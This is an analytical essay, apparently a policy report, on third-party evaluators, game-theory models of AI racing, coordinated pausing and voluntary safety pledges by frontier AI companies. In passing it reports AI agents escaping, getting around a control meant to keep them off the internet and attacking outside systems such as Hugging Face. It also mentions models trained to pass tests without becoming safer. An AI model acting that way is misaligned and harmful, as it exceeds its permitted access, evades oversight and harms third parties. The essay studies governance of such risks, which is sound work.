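Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. A Japanese account of the terms, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), reports that customer data, legally privileged documents and details of how Anthropic's models are built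 are off limits. To keep the details about its models from competitors, Anthropic shares them only when they matter to an assessment, because evaluators also work with other companies and might disclose them by accident. It also keeps the six apart from the rest of METR.

METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safeguards without the company's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, and Anthropic makes the final decision on what falls into them, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

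These terms are much better than the earlier ones. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, the company could review and edit METR's summary, which METR then approved. Anthropic could have blocked publication of another review, which METR published on 20 October, also under older terms. It removed nothing, even though the review was critical. As 春夏冬 recounts, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. METR gave little credit to Anthropic's safeguards and doubted that the company's methods would reliably have detected a high risk.

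METR also disagreed with Anthropic on the kind of judgement that had worried Karnofsky. Anthropic's August risk report covered the risk that AI might automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen the company's private evidence and had nothing to lose if the threshold had been crossed, and it was less sure than Anthropic that the models were still below it. Under a policy with an automatic pause, a disagreement like this could decide whether a company had to stop.

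Competition still limits what the public can learn. Also in November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could remove any information from the assessment that wasn't already public, a much broader right than the one it described in October. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate concern, and helping rivals move faster could itself be dangerous. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on how quickly AI is speeding up AI research, which is what they would most want to check.

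### Who can send the evaluators home

Amodei compared the evaluators to the officials whom bank supervisors place inside large banks. But while a bank can't dismiss its government examiner, METR's team works under a contract with Anthropic, and no law obliges Anthropic to keep it there. Gyges (2026) made this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, before the company announced its terms, arguing that METR had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also thought METR was too small for the job and too close to the people it would be checking, since some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Six evaluators is few for a company that had around 5,400 employees, or 900 per evaluator, going by the headcount behind the July tally of "Pacing the Frontier" signatories.

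Funding is less of a problem for METR than for some other evaluators because it relies on donations, though AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and pays it directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks funding from government or pooled from several sources would be better. Anthropic has promised a proposal on government support for evaluators by 15 December.

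If Anthropic ended METR's access after a critical report, METR could say so publicly, and Anthropic would have to explain itself to employees and customers who had heard it praise the arrangement. That makes the commitment harder to abandon than a written promise in a safety framework. However, Anthropic could keep the evaluators and ignore their findings. Apollo Research, another evaluator, warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such arrangements may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions. Cotra doubts that anyone can yet audit these risks properly, because companies don't make standardised claims about safety and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

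### Whether OpenAI followed

Amodei's "race to the top" theory predicts that rivals will copy a practice like this one, and at first they seemed to. On 12 September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, the signatories of the White House accord promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, although this doesn't require employee-like access.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for what it called a first phase. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had hired them voluntarily. But he argued that the agreements gave them less than employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company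 was retreating from that pledge, though he hoped he was wrong and that the first phase would lead to more.

Anthropic's example therefore had an effect within two months, without a law. But what it prompted was weaker than the original practice, as one would expect if a company can get most of the credit for a practice by adopting part of it. Researchers choosing between job offers may know the difference between an assessor with a project and one with a desk and a staff login, but most customers won't.

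### The dismissals at OpenAI

Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk to the evaluators. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. OpenAI had a dispute over this in October, five weeks before it signed its agreements.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

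The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts differ more over motive than over events. A company that gives evaluators access still needs confidentiality rules, and an employee could break a reasonable one while trying to help. A company could also use such a rule to fire people whose disclosures embarrassed it. Outsiders can't tell which happened here without the investigation's findings. Even if OpenAI is entirely right, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious about reporting problems to METR, because they will remember that three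 colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved contact with it.

Others had already resigned. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI said that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. People who resign can speak more freely about what they saw, but they are no longer inside the company to show an evaluator where to look.

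The law offers limited help to employees who stay. Senate Bill 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to state or federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act. It doesn't cover reports to METR, a private organisation outside the company. OpenAI could close this gap by stating in its agreements with assessors what employees may tell them without permission, and by promising not to punish employees for sharing that information.

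## How commitments shared by rivals change each company's incentives

Kaplan said Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause because its competitors would have kept going. A promise shared by rivals is meant to remove that problem. Whether it does depends on what each company could gain by breaking it, and a small model with invented numbers helps show which factors matter.

### Two companies, each careful or fast

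Imagine that two companies share a market. Each can be careful, which means testing thoroughly and delaying a release when the tests go badly, or it can be fast. All the numbers are illustrative:

- Each company starts with 50.
- Being careful costs a company *c* = 5.
- A careful company loses *d* = 15 in business to a fast rival, which gains the same amount.
- Each fast company causes an expected loss of *a* = 10 to both companies. This could be an even chance of an accident that costs each of them 20.

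| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 20, B gets 55 |
| **A is fast** | A gets 55, B gets 20 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

If only A is careful, A gets 50 − 5 − 15 − 10 = 20 and B gets 50 + 15 − 10 = 55.

Whatever B does, A gets 10 more by being fast: 55 instead of 45 if B is careful, and 30 instead of 20 if B is fast. B has the same incentive, so both choose speed and get 30 each, although each would get 45 if both were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios saw in the industry.

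The dilemma depends on how much harm the companies expect to suffer themselves. If *a* were below 2.5, they would rather both be fast, and if it were above 20, each would be careful without any agreement. The table doesn't include harm to the public, so even a severe accident can leave the companies' choices unchanged if it mostly hurts other people.

### Rewards and penalties

Now suppose some customers and staff, worth *r* in total, leave a fast company for a careful rival. Suppose also that an inspector catches a fast company with probability *q* and imposes a penalty *P*, so a fast company pays an average of *qP* in penalties.

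If B is careful, A gets 45 from care and 55 − *r* − *qP* from speed. If B is fast, A gets 20 + *r* from care and 30 − *qP* from speed. In both cases care is better when *r* + *qP* is more than 10. The general rule is:

*r* + *qP* > *d* + *c* − *a*

The right-hand side is what a company gains by being fast. It wins business or avoids losing it (*d*) and saves the cost of care (*c*), but suffers its own share of the harm it causes (*a*). On the left-hand side, market rewards (*r*) and enforcement (*qP*) are two ways to reach the same threshold. Amodei's race to the top relies on the first and a regulator relies on the second, but a little of each may be enough.

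The evidence on customers suggests that *r* is small for precautions that protect strangers. If *r* is 3, then *qP* has to be more than 7. The penalty must then exceed 7 if inspectors catch every violation, 14 if they catch half, and 70 if they catch a tenth. A penalty of 70 is more than the company had to begin with, so heavy fines can make up for weak inspection only to a point.

If nobody checks a pledge, *q* is zero and the pledge adds nothing to *qP*, whatever penalty the companies wrote into it. It also adds nothing if violations are visible but go unpunished. An unchecked pledge might still increase *r* by making customers and staff angrier about a broken promise, but only if they found out about it. The model also leaves out conscience, which may keep some leaders to their word.

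Cooperation can also lower the threshold by reducing the cost of care, *c*. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways for rivals to share the work, including joint safety tests, reports on one another's accidents and shared computing power. If these reduced *c* from 5 to 2, the threshold would fall from 10 to 7.

### A competitor outside the agreement

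Suppose a third company hasn't signed the agreement, and takes *L* from each careful company but nothing from a fast one. The two companies that keep the agreement then get 45 − *L* each, which is more than the 30 each would get if both were fast, as long as *L* is below 15. If *L* is 8, each gets 37.

But the outsider also makes cheating more tempting, because a company that speeds up wins back *L* as well. Care is now the better choice only if *r* + *qP* is more than 10 + *L*. With *L* at 8, the threshold rises from 10 to 18. An outsider can make an agreement much harder to enforce even when the agreement is still clearly worth having.

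The limit of 15 leaves out any harm the outsider does. It would stay at 15 if the outsider did the same harm with or without the agreement, because that harm would reduce both totals equally. But the business the outsider takes from careful companies might fund more dangerous models. If those models did another 6 in harm to each member, the agreement would be worthwhile only while *L* was below 9.

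### Companies that would be careful if they trusted each other

So far, a second fast company has done as much harm as the first. That may be wrong for the worst accidents, where one company's failure could ruin everyone. Suppose instead that a single fast company causes a loss of 22 to both companies and a second one adds nothing:

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 8, B gets 43 |
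| **A is fast** | A gets 43, B gets 8 | A gets 28, B gets 28 |

A now prefers care if it expects B to be careful (45 against 43) and speed if it expects B to be fast (28 against 8). Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, but who will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other will help. Neither company has a reason to break an agreement that it expects the other to keep, but two companies that distrust each other can get stuck choosing speed.

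A needs to be very sure of B. If *p* is the probability that B will be careful, care is better for A when

45*p* + 8(1 − *p*) > 43*p* + 28(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above 91 percent. An expected penalty of 8 would reduce this to 55 percent. The same penalty would have failed in the original game, where the threshold was 10. Modest enforcement can therefore achieve a lot if the companies mainly need reassurance.

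Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then working at OpenAI, made the same comparison in general terms in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They concluded that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, gain a lot when all are careful and lose a lot when all are careless. Cooperation is also more likely if a company loses little by being the only careful one and gains little by being the only careless one.

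Distrust between rivals can lead to more distrust. Companies may not be able to tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement, so they may mistake an innocent error for cheating and cheat in response. Tolerating some apparent violations helps prevent this. This analysis assumes that whoever develops a technology first gains at least a moderate advantage, which may not be true of AI.

The incentives in the real race depend partly on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the prize. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, two sides decide whether to build superintelligence. Only the first system matters, and nothing changes if neither side builds one. Let *x* be the chance that the system causes a catastrophe, *W* the value of winning and *D* the damage from a catastrophe. Building while the other side waits is worth (1 − *x*)*W* − *xD*, which is negative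 when *x* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). If *D* is nine times *W*, that threshold is 10 percent, and above it both sides will keep an agreement not to build if they trust it.

This result depends on what the people in charge want. A commenter on the post pointed out that superintelligence might save a leader from dying of old age. A leader who therefore valued winning as much as they feared catastrophe would keep building until the risk reached 50 percent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, partly because the prize is overrated and partly because racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

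*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied a game with both kinds of incentive. Two players run rival AI companies and choose safe or unsafe development in each round. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reused the game with language models as players, the game lasts nine rounds on average, and the company ahead at the end wins 100. Unsafe choices also bring a risk of losing everything, and the experimenters set the maximum for that risk.

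If the maximum risk is 60 percent, two players who are always safe get 59 each. A player who is always unsafe gets an average of about 49 against a safe one, so neither safe player has a reason to cheat. Against an unsafe opponent, a player gets 27 by being unsafe and only 5 by being safe. This is an assurance game, and it remains one while the maximum risk is between about 52 and 92 percent. Below that range, two safe players would each be tempted to cheat.

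Falling behind in the game drove players towards unsafe development. That is a bad sign for agreements between unequal companies, since the company that is behind may be the first to break them. But the game's risk falls only on the company that takes it, so its percentages don't carry over to disasters that would hurt everyone.

### Rivals that meet again

Frontier AI companies release models repeatedly, so a company that cheats has to consider how its rivals will respond next time. In the original game, suppose A and B agree to be careful until one of them is fast, and to be fast from then on. Cheating raises a company's payoff by 10 in one round and lowers it by 15 in every later round. The company does better by keeping the agreement if it values each round at least 40 percent as much as the one before.

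Retaliation by rivals can replace a regulator's penalty, but only if they detect cheating. If cheating went unnoticed for four rounds, the companies would have to value each round at least 80 percent as much as the one before for retaliation to deter it. Retaliation also does little to deter a company that expects its next model to win the race permanently. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game the companies play only once.

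*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a more realistic model. Two firms can change their speed of development at any time, while safety research advances at a steady, slower speed. The firms are in no danger while capabilities stay within what safety research can handle, but beyond that they risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

They found three possibilities:

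- When the risk is low, the firms race.
- When it is moderate, they may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other.
- When it is high, racing is no longer stable but pacing is.

Pacing becomes possible once the risk outweighs the growth in profits that the firms give up by slowing down together. Racing remains possible until the risk outweighs what one firm gives up by slowing down alone, which is more. In one example, where the risk is close to that upper limit, a leader that slows down alone for a while loses only 1.5 percent of its expected payoff, but that is enough to make it race. Even when the risk is high, a leader may keep racing if safety research is so far behind that waiting for it would take too long.

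Fudenberg and Koh also considered what happens when a firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. If safety research advances at half speed, a firm that races secretly for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed development. The longer the delay, the more a firm gains by cheating. At moderate levels of risk, pacing fails once the delay passes a certain length.

They suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR's could shorten the delay. To do so, the evaluators would have to let rivals know how fast a company was moving. Redactions like those Anthropic made to METR's assessment would therefore make an agreement on speed harder to keep.

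### When information makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In its model, several teams race once to build a transformative AI. Each team has a random level of ability and decides how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The less safety the winner kept, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

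Two other things affect the result. One is how much ability matters compared with taking risks. The other is enmity, which runs from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The table applies their formulas to four cases:

| Teams | Enmity | Importance of ability | Disaster risk if no team knows any team's ability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
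|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In all four cases, the race is safest when the teams know nothing, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind will give up safety to stay ahead, while a team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to take that risk. Full information, where every team knows everything, isn't always riskier than each team knowing only about itself. In the last row, where the teams are less hostile and ability matters little, full information reduces the risk from 78 to 67 percent.

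Armstrong and colleagues disagree with Fudenberg and Koh mainly because the race in Armstrong's model happens only once. In that race, a team can use what it learns about its rivals only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that compete repeatedly can also use the information to punish cheating, and the prospect of punishment may deter it. So publishing how close the race is may be dangerous until the rivals have an agreement, and helpful after that.

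Auditors can verify that a company has met some obligations, such as running its safety tests, without revealing how capable its models are. A speed limit on AI development is much harder to verify this way, because somebody has to know how fast the company's models are improving.

### More than two companies

Agreements become harder to reach as more companies join the race, and the race may become more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more firms, more of the industry's resources go to speed. Above a certain number, the firms keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if it succeeds. In some circumstances, mergers or binding commitments can help. People worried about regulatory capture won't like mergers, because merging leaves fewer and larger companies.

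*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two identical players in which safety knowledge grows at a rate neither controls. It concludes that smaller disasters won't stop the race as long as the winner takes everything, but that liability or sharing the prize could weaken the incentive to be first. In the two-company model, sharing the prize reduces *d*. OpenAI's training pause after its agents escaped suggests that a smaller disaster can interrupt the race, at least briefly.

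Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantified the difference between one company's restraint and a rule that applies to every company. In the model, three companies race from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The baseline assumes that this takes 18 months at racing speed, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan took these figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and they are not estimates of the real risk.

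| Who slows down | Share of computing that the others spend on making models more capable | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 75% |
| One company | 35% | 57% |
| All three | None left racing | 6% |

Slowing down here means cutting this research to almost nothing. If all three companies did so, the 18 months would stretch to 69. One company that slows down alone achieves only 27 percent of what the common rule achieves, though it still reduces the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, which is a large reduction. But it would also give up most of its chance of winning, so it has little incentive to slow down alone.

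Gan concludes that a voluntary promise to go slowly wouldn't last, because each company would gain by speeding up again. Under a common rule, a 0.25-point reduction in accumulated risk would justify another month's delay. A racing company would want an 8.3-point reduction, mostly because the delay hurts its chance of winning. If being first mattered half as much, the three companies would slow down without any rule, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49 percent.

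Requiring more safety work reduces risk much less without a shared limit on speed. In Gan's model, when each company's share of computing spent on safety rose from 5 to 25 percent, the companies also raced faster, and the chance of catastrophe fell from 75 to 54 percent. Adding a common limit on speed lowered it to 4 percent.

A common rule reduces the risk of catastrophe by much less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan assumed a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at racing speed, the rule reduced it by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the baseline. The model also leaves out the revenue that companies earn along the way, and it assumes each company chooses one pace and keeps to it. Real companies can change pace when a rival pulls ahead or after an accident.

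### Coordinated pausing

A permanent speed limit is a lot to ask of rivals. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a narrower commitment, under which companies stop only when somebody finds a dangerous capability. It has five steps:

1. Someone tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
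3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer and outside experts investigate the danger and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety standard, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The third step changes the incentives. If rivals have to stop too, a company loses less of its lead from an honest result, which would ease the pressure on testers that Karnofsky described. Companies also have a reason to share safety research, because a rival's failed test can interrupt their own work.

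The scheme could take four forms, which differ mostly in who checks and what happens to a company that refuses to stop:

| Form | Who checks | What a company risks by carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Only whistleblowers and the public | Bad publicity |
| Agreement among developers | The other developers | A penalty set by contract |
| One auditor for all developers | The auditor | Breaking its contract with the auditor |
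| Legal requirement | A regulator | Fines and other legal penalties |

In the two-company model, voluntary pausing leaves *q*, the chance of being caught, low and *P*, the penalty, uncertain. A contract fixes *P*, but a company may choose to pay it instead of pausing. If speed is worth 10 and the penalty is 8, the company comes out ahead by paying even when it is certain to be caught. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue to prevent this. A shared auditor raises *q* because it has access to the models and applies the same tests to every company. Alaga and Schuett consider the shared auditor the best compromise between what would be good for society and what companies might accept, though they think the law should eventually require pausing.

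Companies could abuse the scheme. A leading company might exaggerate a danger to hold back its rivals, and a trailing company might do so to gain time to catch up. A developer could also train its models to pass the tests without making them safer, or release a different version from the one the auditor saw. Secret tests and repeated checks after release would make both harder. Even an honest pause could end badly if researchers kept improving their methods on small models and then applied all the improvements at once.

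The proposal leaves open how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause and which models count as similar, both of which are hard to define. Companies will leave the scheme if the trigger is too sensitive, but a dangerous model will get through if it isn't sensitive enough. A narrow definition of "similar" would let most rivals keep working, and the company that reported the danger would again fall behind. Developers also can't restrict access to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so Alaga and Schuett want participants not to release frontier models in this form.

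They were not very worried that American pauses would help China, partly because they thought Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier language models. That was more plausible in 2023 than it is now.

The companies also have to agree on when to start again. The developer whose model failed will often need the longest to fix it, while rivals with milder problems will want to resume sooner. If each company decides for itself, the one that reported the danger may still lose its lead, and the next one to find something worrying will have a reason to keep quiet. A shared auditor or a regulator could make that decision instead. But a rival whose models are safe will object to waiting for a competitor, and it stands to gain more by leaving the scheme as the wait gets longer.

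## What AI companies have promised jointly, and who checks

Since 2023, frontier AI companies have made promises alongside one another, usually at a government's invitation, but they have never gone as far as agreeing that all of them will stop work when one finds a danger. A company deciding whether to keep such a promise will want to know if its rivals are keeping theirs. Whether it can find out depends largely on what is listed in the last two columns of this table.

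| Commitment | Who is bound | To what | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | Eight promises, including outside testing and protecting model weights | Nobody officially | Bad publicity |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | Publishing a safety framework, and holding back models whose risks are intolerable | Nobody officially | Bad publicity |
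| Federal review of new models, August 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others | Letting the government review frontier models before wider release | Federal officials, on unpublished terms | No published penalty |
| White House accord, September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia | Four layers of controls and audits | The company's own staff and board, and an outside auditor | No announced penalty |

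### The promises of 2023

The Biden administration announced the first set of joint promises in July 2023 with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined the following summer. The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders test their models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated material, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study AI's risks to society, and use AI on society's biggest problems.

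In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues turned the eight promises into a detailed rubric and graded the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on that measure, so the other five averaged about 54 percent.

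A company that scored zero may have had excellent security for its weights and said nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. But a rival reading the public record couldn't distinguish that company from one that had done nothing. If companies have good reasons to keep their precautions secret, somebody they all trust has to inspect the precautions and report only whether they are adequate. The 2023 promises didn't provide for anyone to do this.

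A high score also doesn't prove that the pledge changed anything. When OpenAI promised the White House in July 2023 that it would do this kind of testing, it had already hired outsiders to attack GPT-4 before releasing the model that March. Measuring the pledge's effect would require comparing each company's conduct before and after it signed, preferably alongside similar companies that never did.

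### Seoul and the value of a deadline

The promise companies made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 was easier to check. Each signatory would publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the point at which a risk would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point.

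Several companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published their frameworks in the weeks around the Paris summit. They are unlikely to have all finished then without a deadline, so the timing is fairly good evidence that a joint promise can change what companies do. xAI had published only a draft by February. It said it would revise the draft within three months but took until August.

By December 2025, METR's comparison of safety frameworks covered twelve companies, all of them Seoul signatories. The other eight of the 20 signatories still had nothing METR thought worth comparing. They included the French company Mistral and all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. Seoul was still the only commitment in the table known to include Chinese developers.

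Companies kept their promise to publish frameworks better than their harder promise to halt development in extreme cases. Every signatory made the second promise, but only eight of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting. Anthropic's framework was one of the eight until February 2026, when the company dropped its general promise to pause. That is hard to reconcile with what it signed at Seoul. Anthropic might answer that each company sets its own thresholds. This is true, but it also means a rival would learn little from knowing that Anthropic had complied.

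In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and had taken more than a month to publish a detailed safety report on the model. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. No official body existed to decide who was right, so the only consequences of the alleged breach were an open letter and unwelcome news coverage.

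### The White House accord

The companies signed their most recent joint promise on 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents repeatedly broke into other people's computer systems. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but President Trump called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the others use.

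The text is about a page long. As quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it begins from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company is then to have four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. These cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems unprompted.
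2. An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

This is similar to how large companies check their accounts, and it's a sensible way to keep bad news from getting lost. The same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal security warnings months before the company's models began attacking outside systems. A board committee that heard directly from the people giving the warnings might have asked why nobody had acted.

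Much of the accord wasn't new, however. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies already followed several of the practices and that the leading AI companies already had guardrails like those in the first layer. OpenAI had an internal mechanism to keep its models off the open internet, but the model that attacked Hugging Face got around it. A company can therefore comply with the first layer and still have the accident the accord was meant to prevent. The signatories decide what counts as a "robust" control, and they have agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

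The accord also gives a company very little information about its rivals. All the reports in the four layers go to the company's own board. Under the published terms, neither the other signatories nor the government receives a copy. If Meta's auditor found that its controls were failing, Google would have no way to know unless Meta or the auditor chose to tell someone. The six companies made the same commitments, but each carries them out separately, and none promises to slow down, alone or with the others.

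The accord came with no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball. Trump told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into models this complex, and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch people misusing them. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue a company for deceiving its customers and so might have acted on a broken public promise.

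Those present disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it a start. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) took this to mean that Sacks thought the work was finished. Outsiders were also divided. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but said it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks.

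### What the signatories have done since

The third layer, outside assessment, is the easiest for the public to follow. Anthropic has had METR's embedded evaluators since October, but it had already promised to admit them before the accord. OpenAI presented its November agreements with outside assessors as fulfilling the accord, so the accord probably had some effect on OpenAI, though that effect may have been to give it a less demanding standard than Altman's earlier pledge.

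Google's and Meta's policy statements suggest that the two companies might read the same promise differently. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy statements of five companies. Google favours annual audits by established audit firms, which would at first mostly check whether a company had followed its own stated process. Meta's statement, an essay by Zuckerberg, doesn't mention external audits. A process audit and a team of evaluators with staff logins could both satisfy the accord's third layer, but a competitor would learn much less from the audit.

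OpenAI's biggest legal problem since the summer has come from ordinary law. Duball reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow have brought a class action against the company over the Hugging Face attack, under a California computer fraud statute. If the suit succeeds, OpenAI will have to pay for a failure of the kind that the accord's first layer covers, and it would owe the same amount if it had never signed the accord.

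### The review that only the government can see

The White House had already reached a different kind of agreement with most of the same companies. On 4 August it met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, who accepted a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. Officials had spent two months writing the framework but had no plans to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). When the review was shortened to 30 days, Politico called it the AI industry's "latest victory" against heavier oversight, as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

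Unlike the other three commitments, this review has the government itself examine the model. Companies that skip it may also face an unofficial penalty. The government restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI over the summer, so a company could reasonably worry that the government would force a review if it declined.

But the secrecy wastes much of that advantage. Suppose Google submits a model and waits 30 days while OpenAI releases one without waiting. OpenAI may have skipped the review, or its model may have fallen below a classified threshold. Officials know which happened, but Google may not. If Google wrongly guesses that OpenAI skipped the review, it has a reason to skip the next one itself. The government could prevent this by publishing the dates each review began and ended, which would reveal almost nothing about the models.

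### Proposals for a common checker

The five companies that Pielemeier and colleagues studied agree that the government should have some role, but not on whether anyone should be able to stop a release:

| Company | Who would check its models | Could anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new federal agency, plus independent assessors | Yes, if the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe |
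| OpenAI | The existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation, plus independent auditors | Its proposal doesn't address this |
| Google | A new industry body, plus audit firms | Not at the government's discretion |
| Microsoft | A new regulator that licenses models and data centers | Yes, by refusing a licence |
| Meta | Government staff, while training is still under way | No, because it rejects review before release |

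Companies would fund Google's industry body, the Federal AI Regulation Organization, and the government would supervise it, as with the standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed in July. But Hassabis wanted frontier models to eventually have to pass tests. In the version of the Google body that Pielemeier and colleagues describe, developers would certify their own models before releasing any that were "significantly more capable", which looks like a weaker check. As of November, Google's body was still only a proposal.

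Self-certification has some value, because an executive who signs a false statement to a regulator takes a bigger risk than one who exaggerates in a blog post, provided that the regulator can punish it. But the rival is still relying on the developer's word, backed by an audit of whether the developer followed its own process, which a company with an undemanding process would pass easily.

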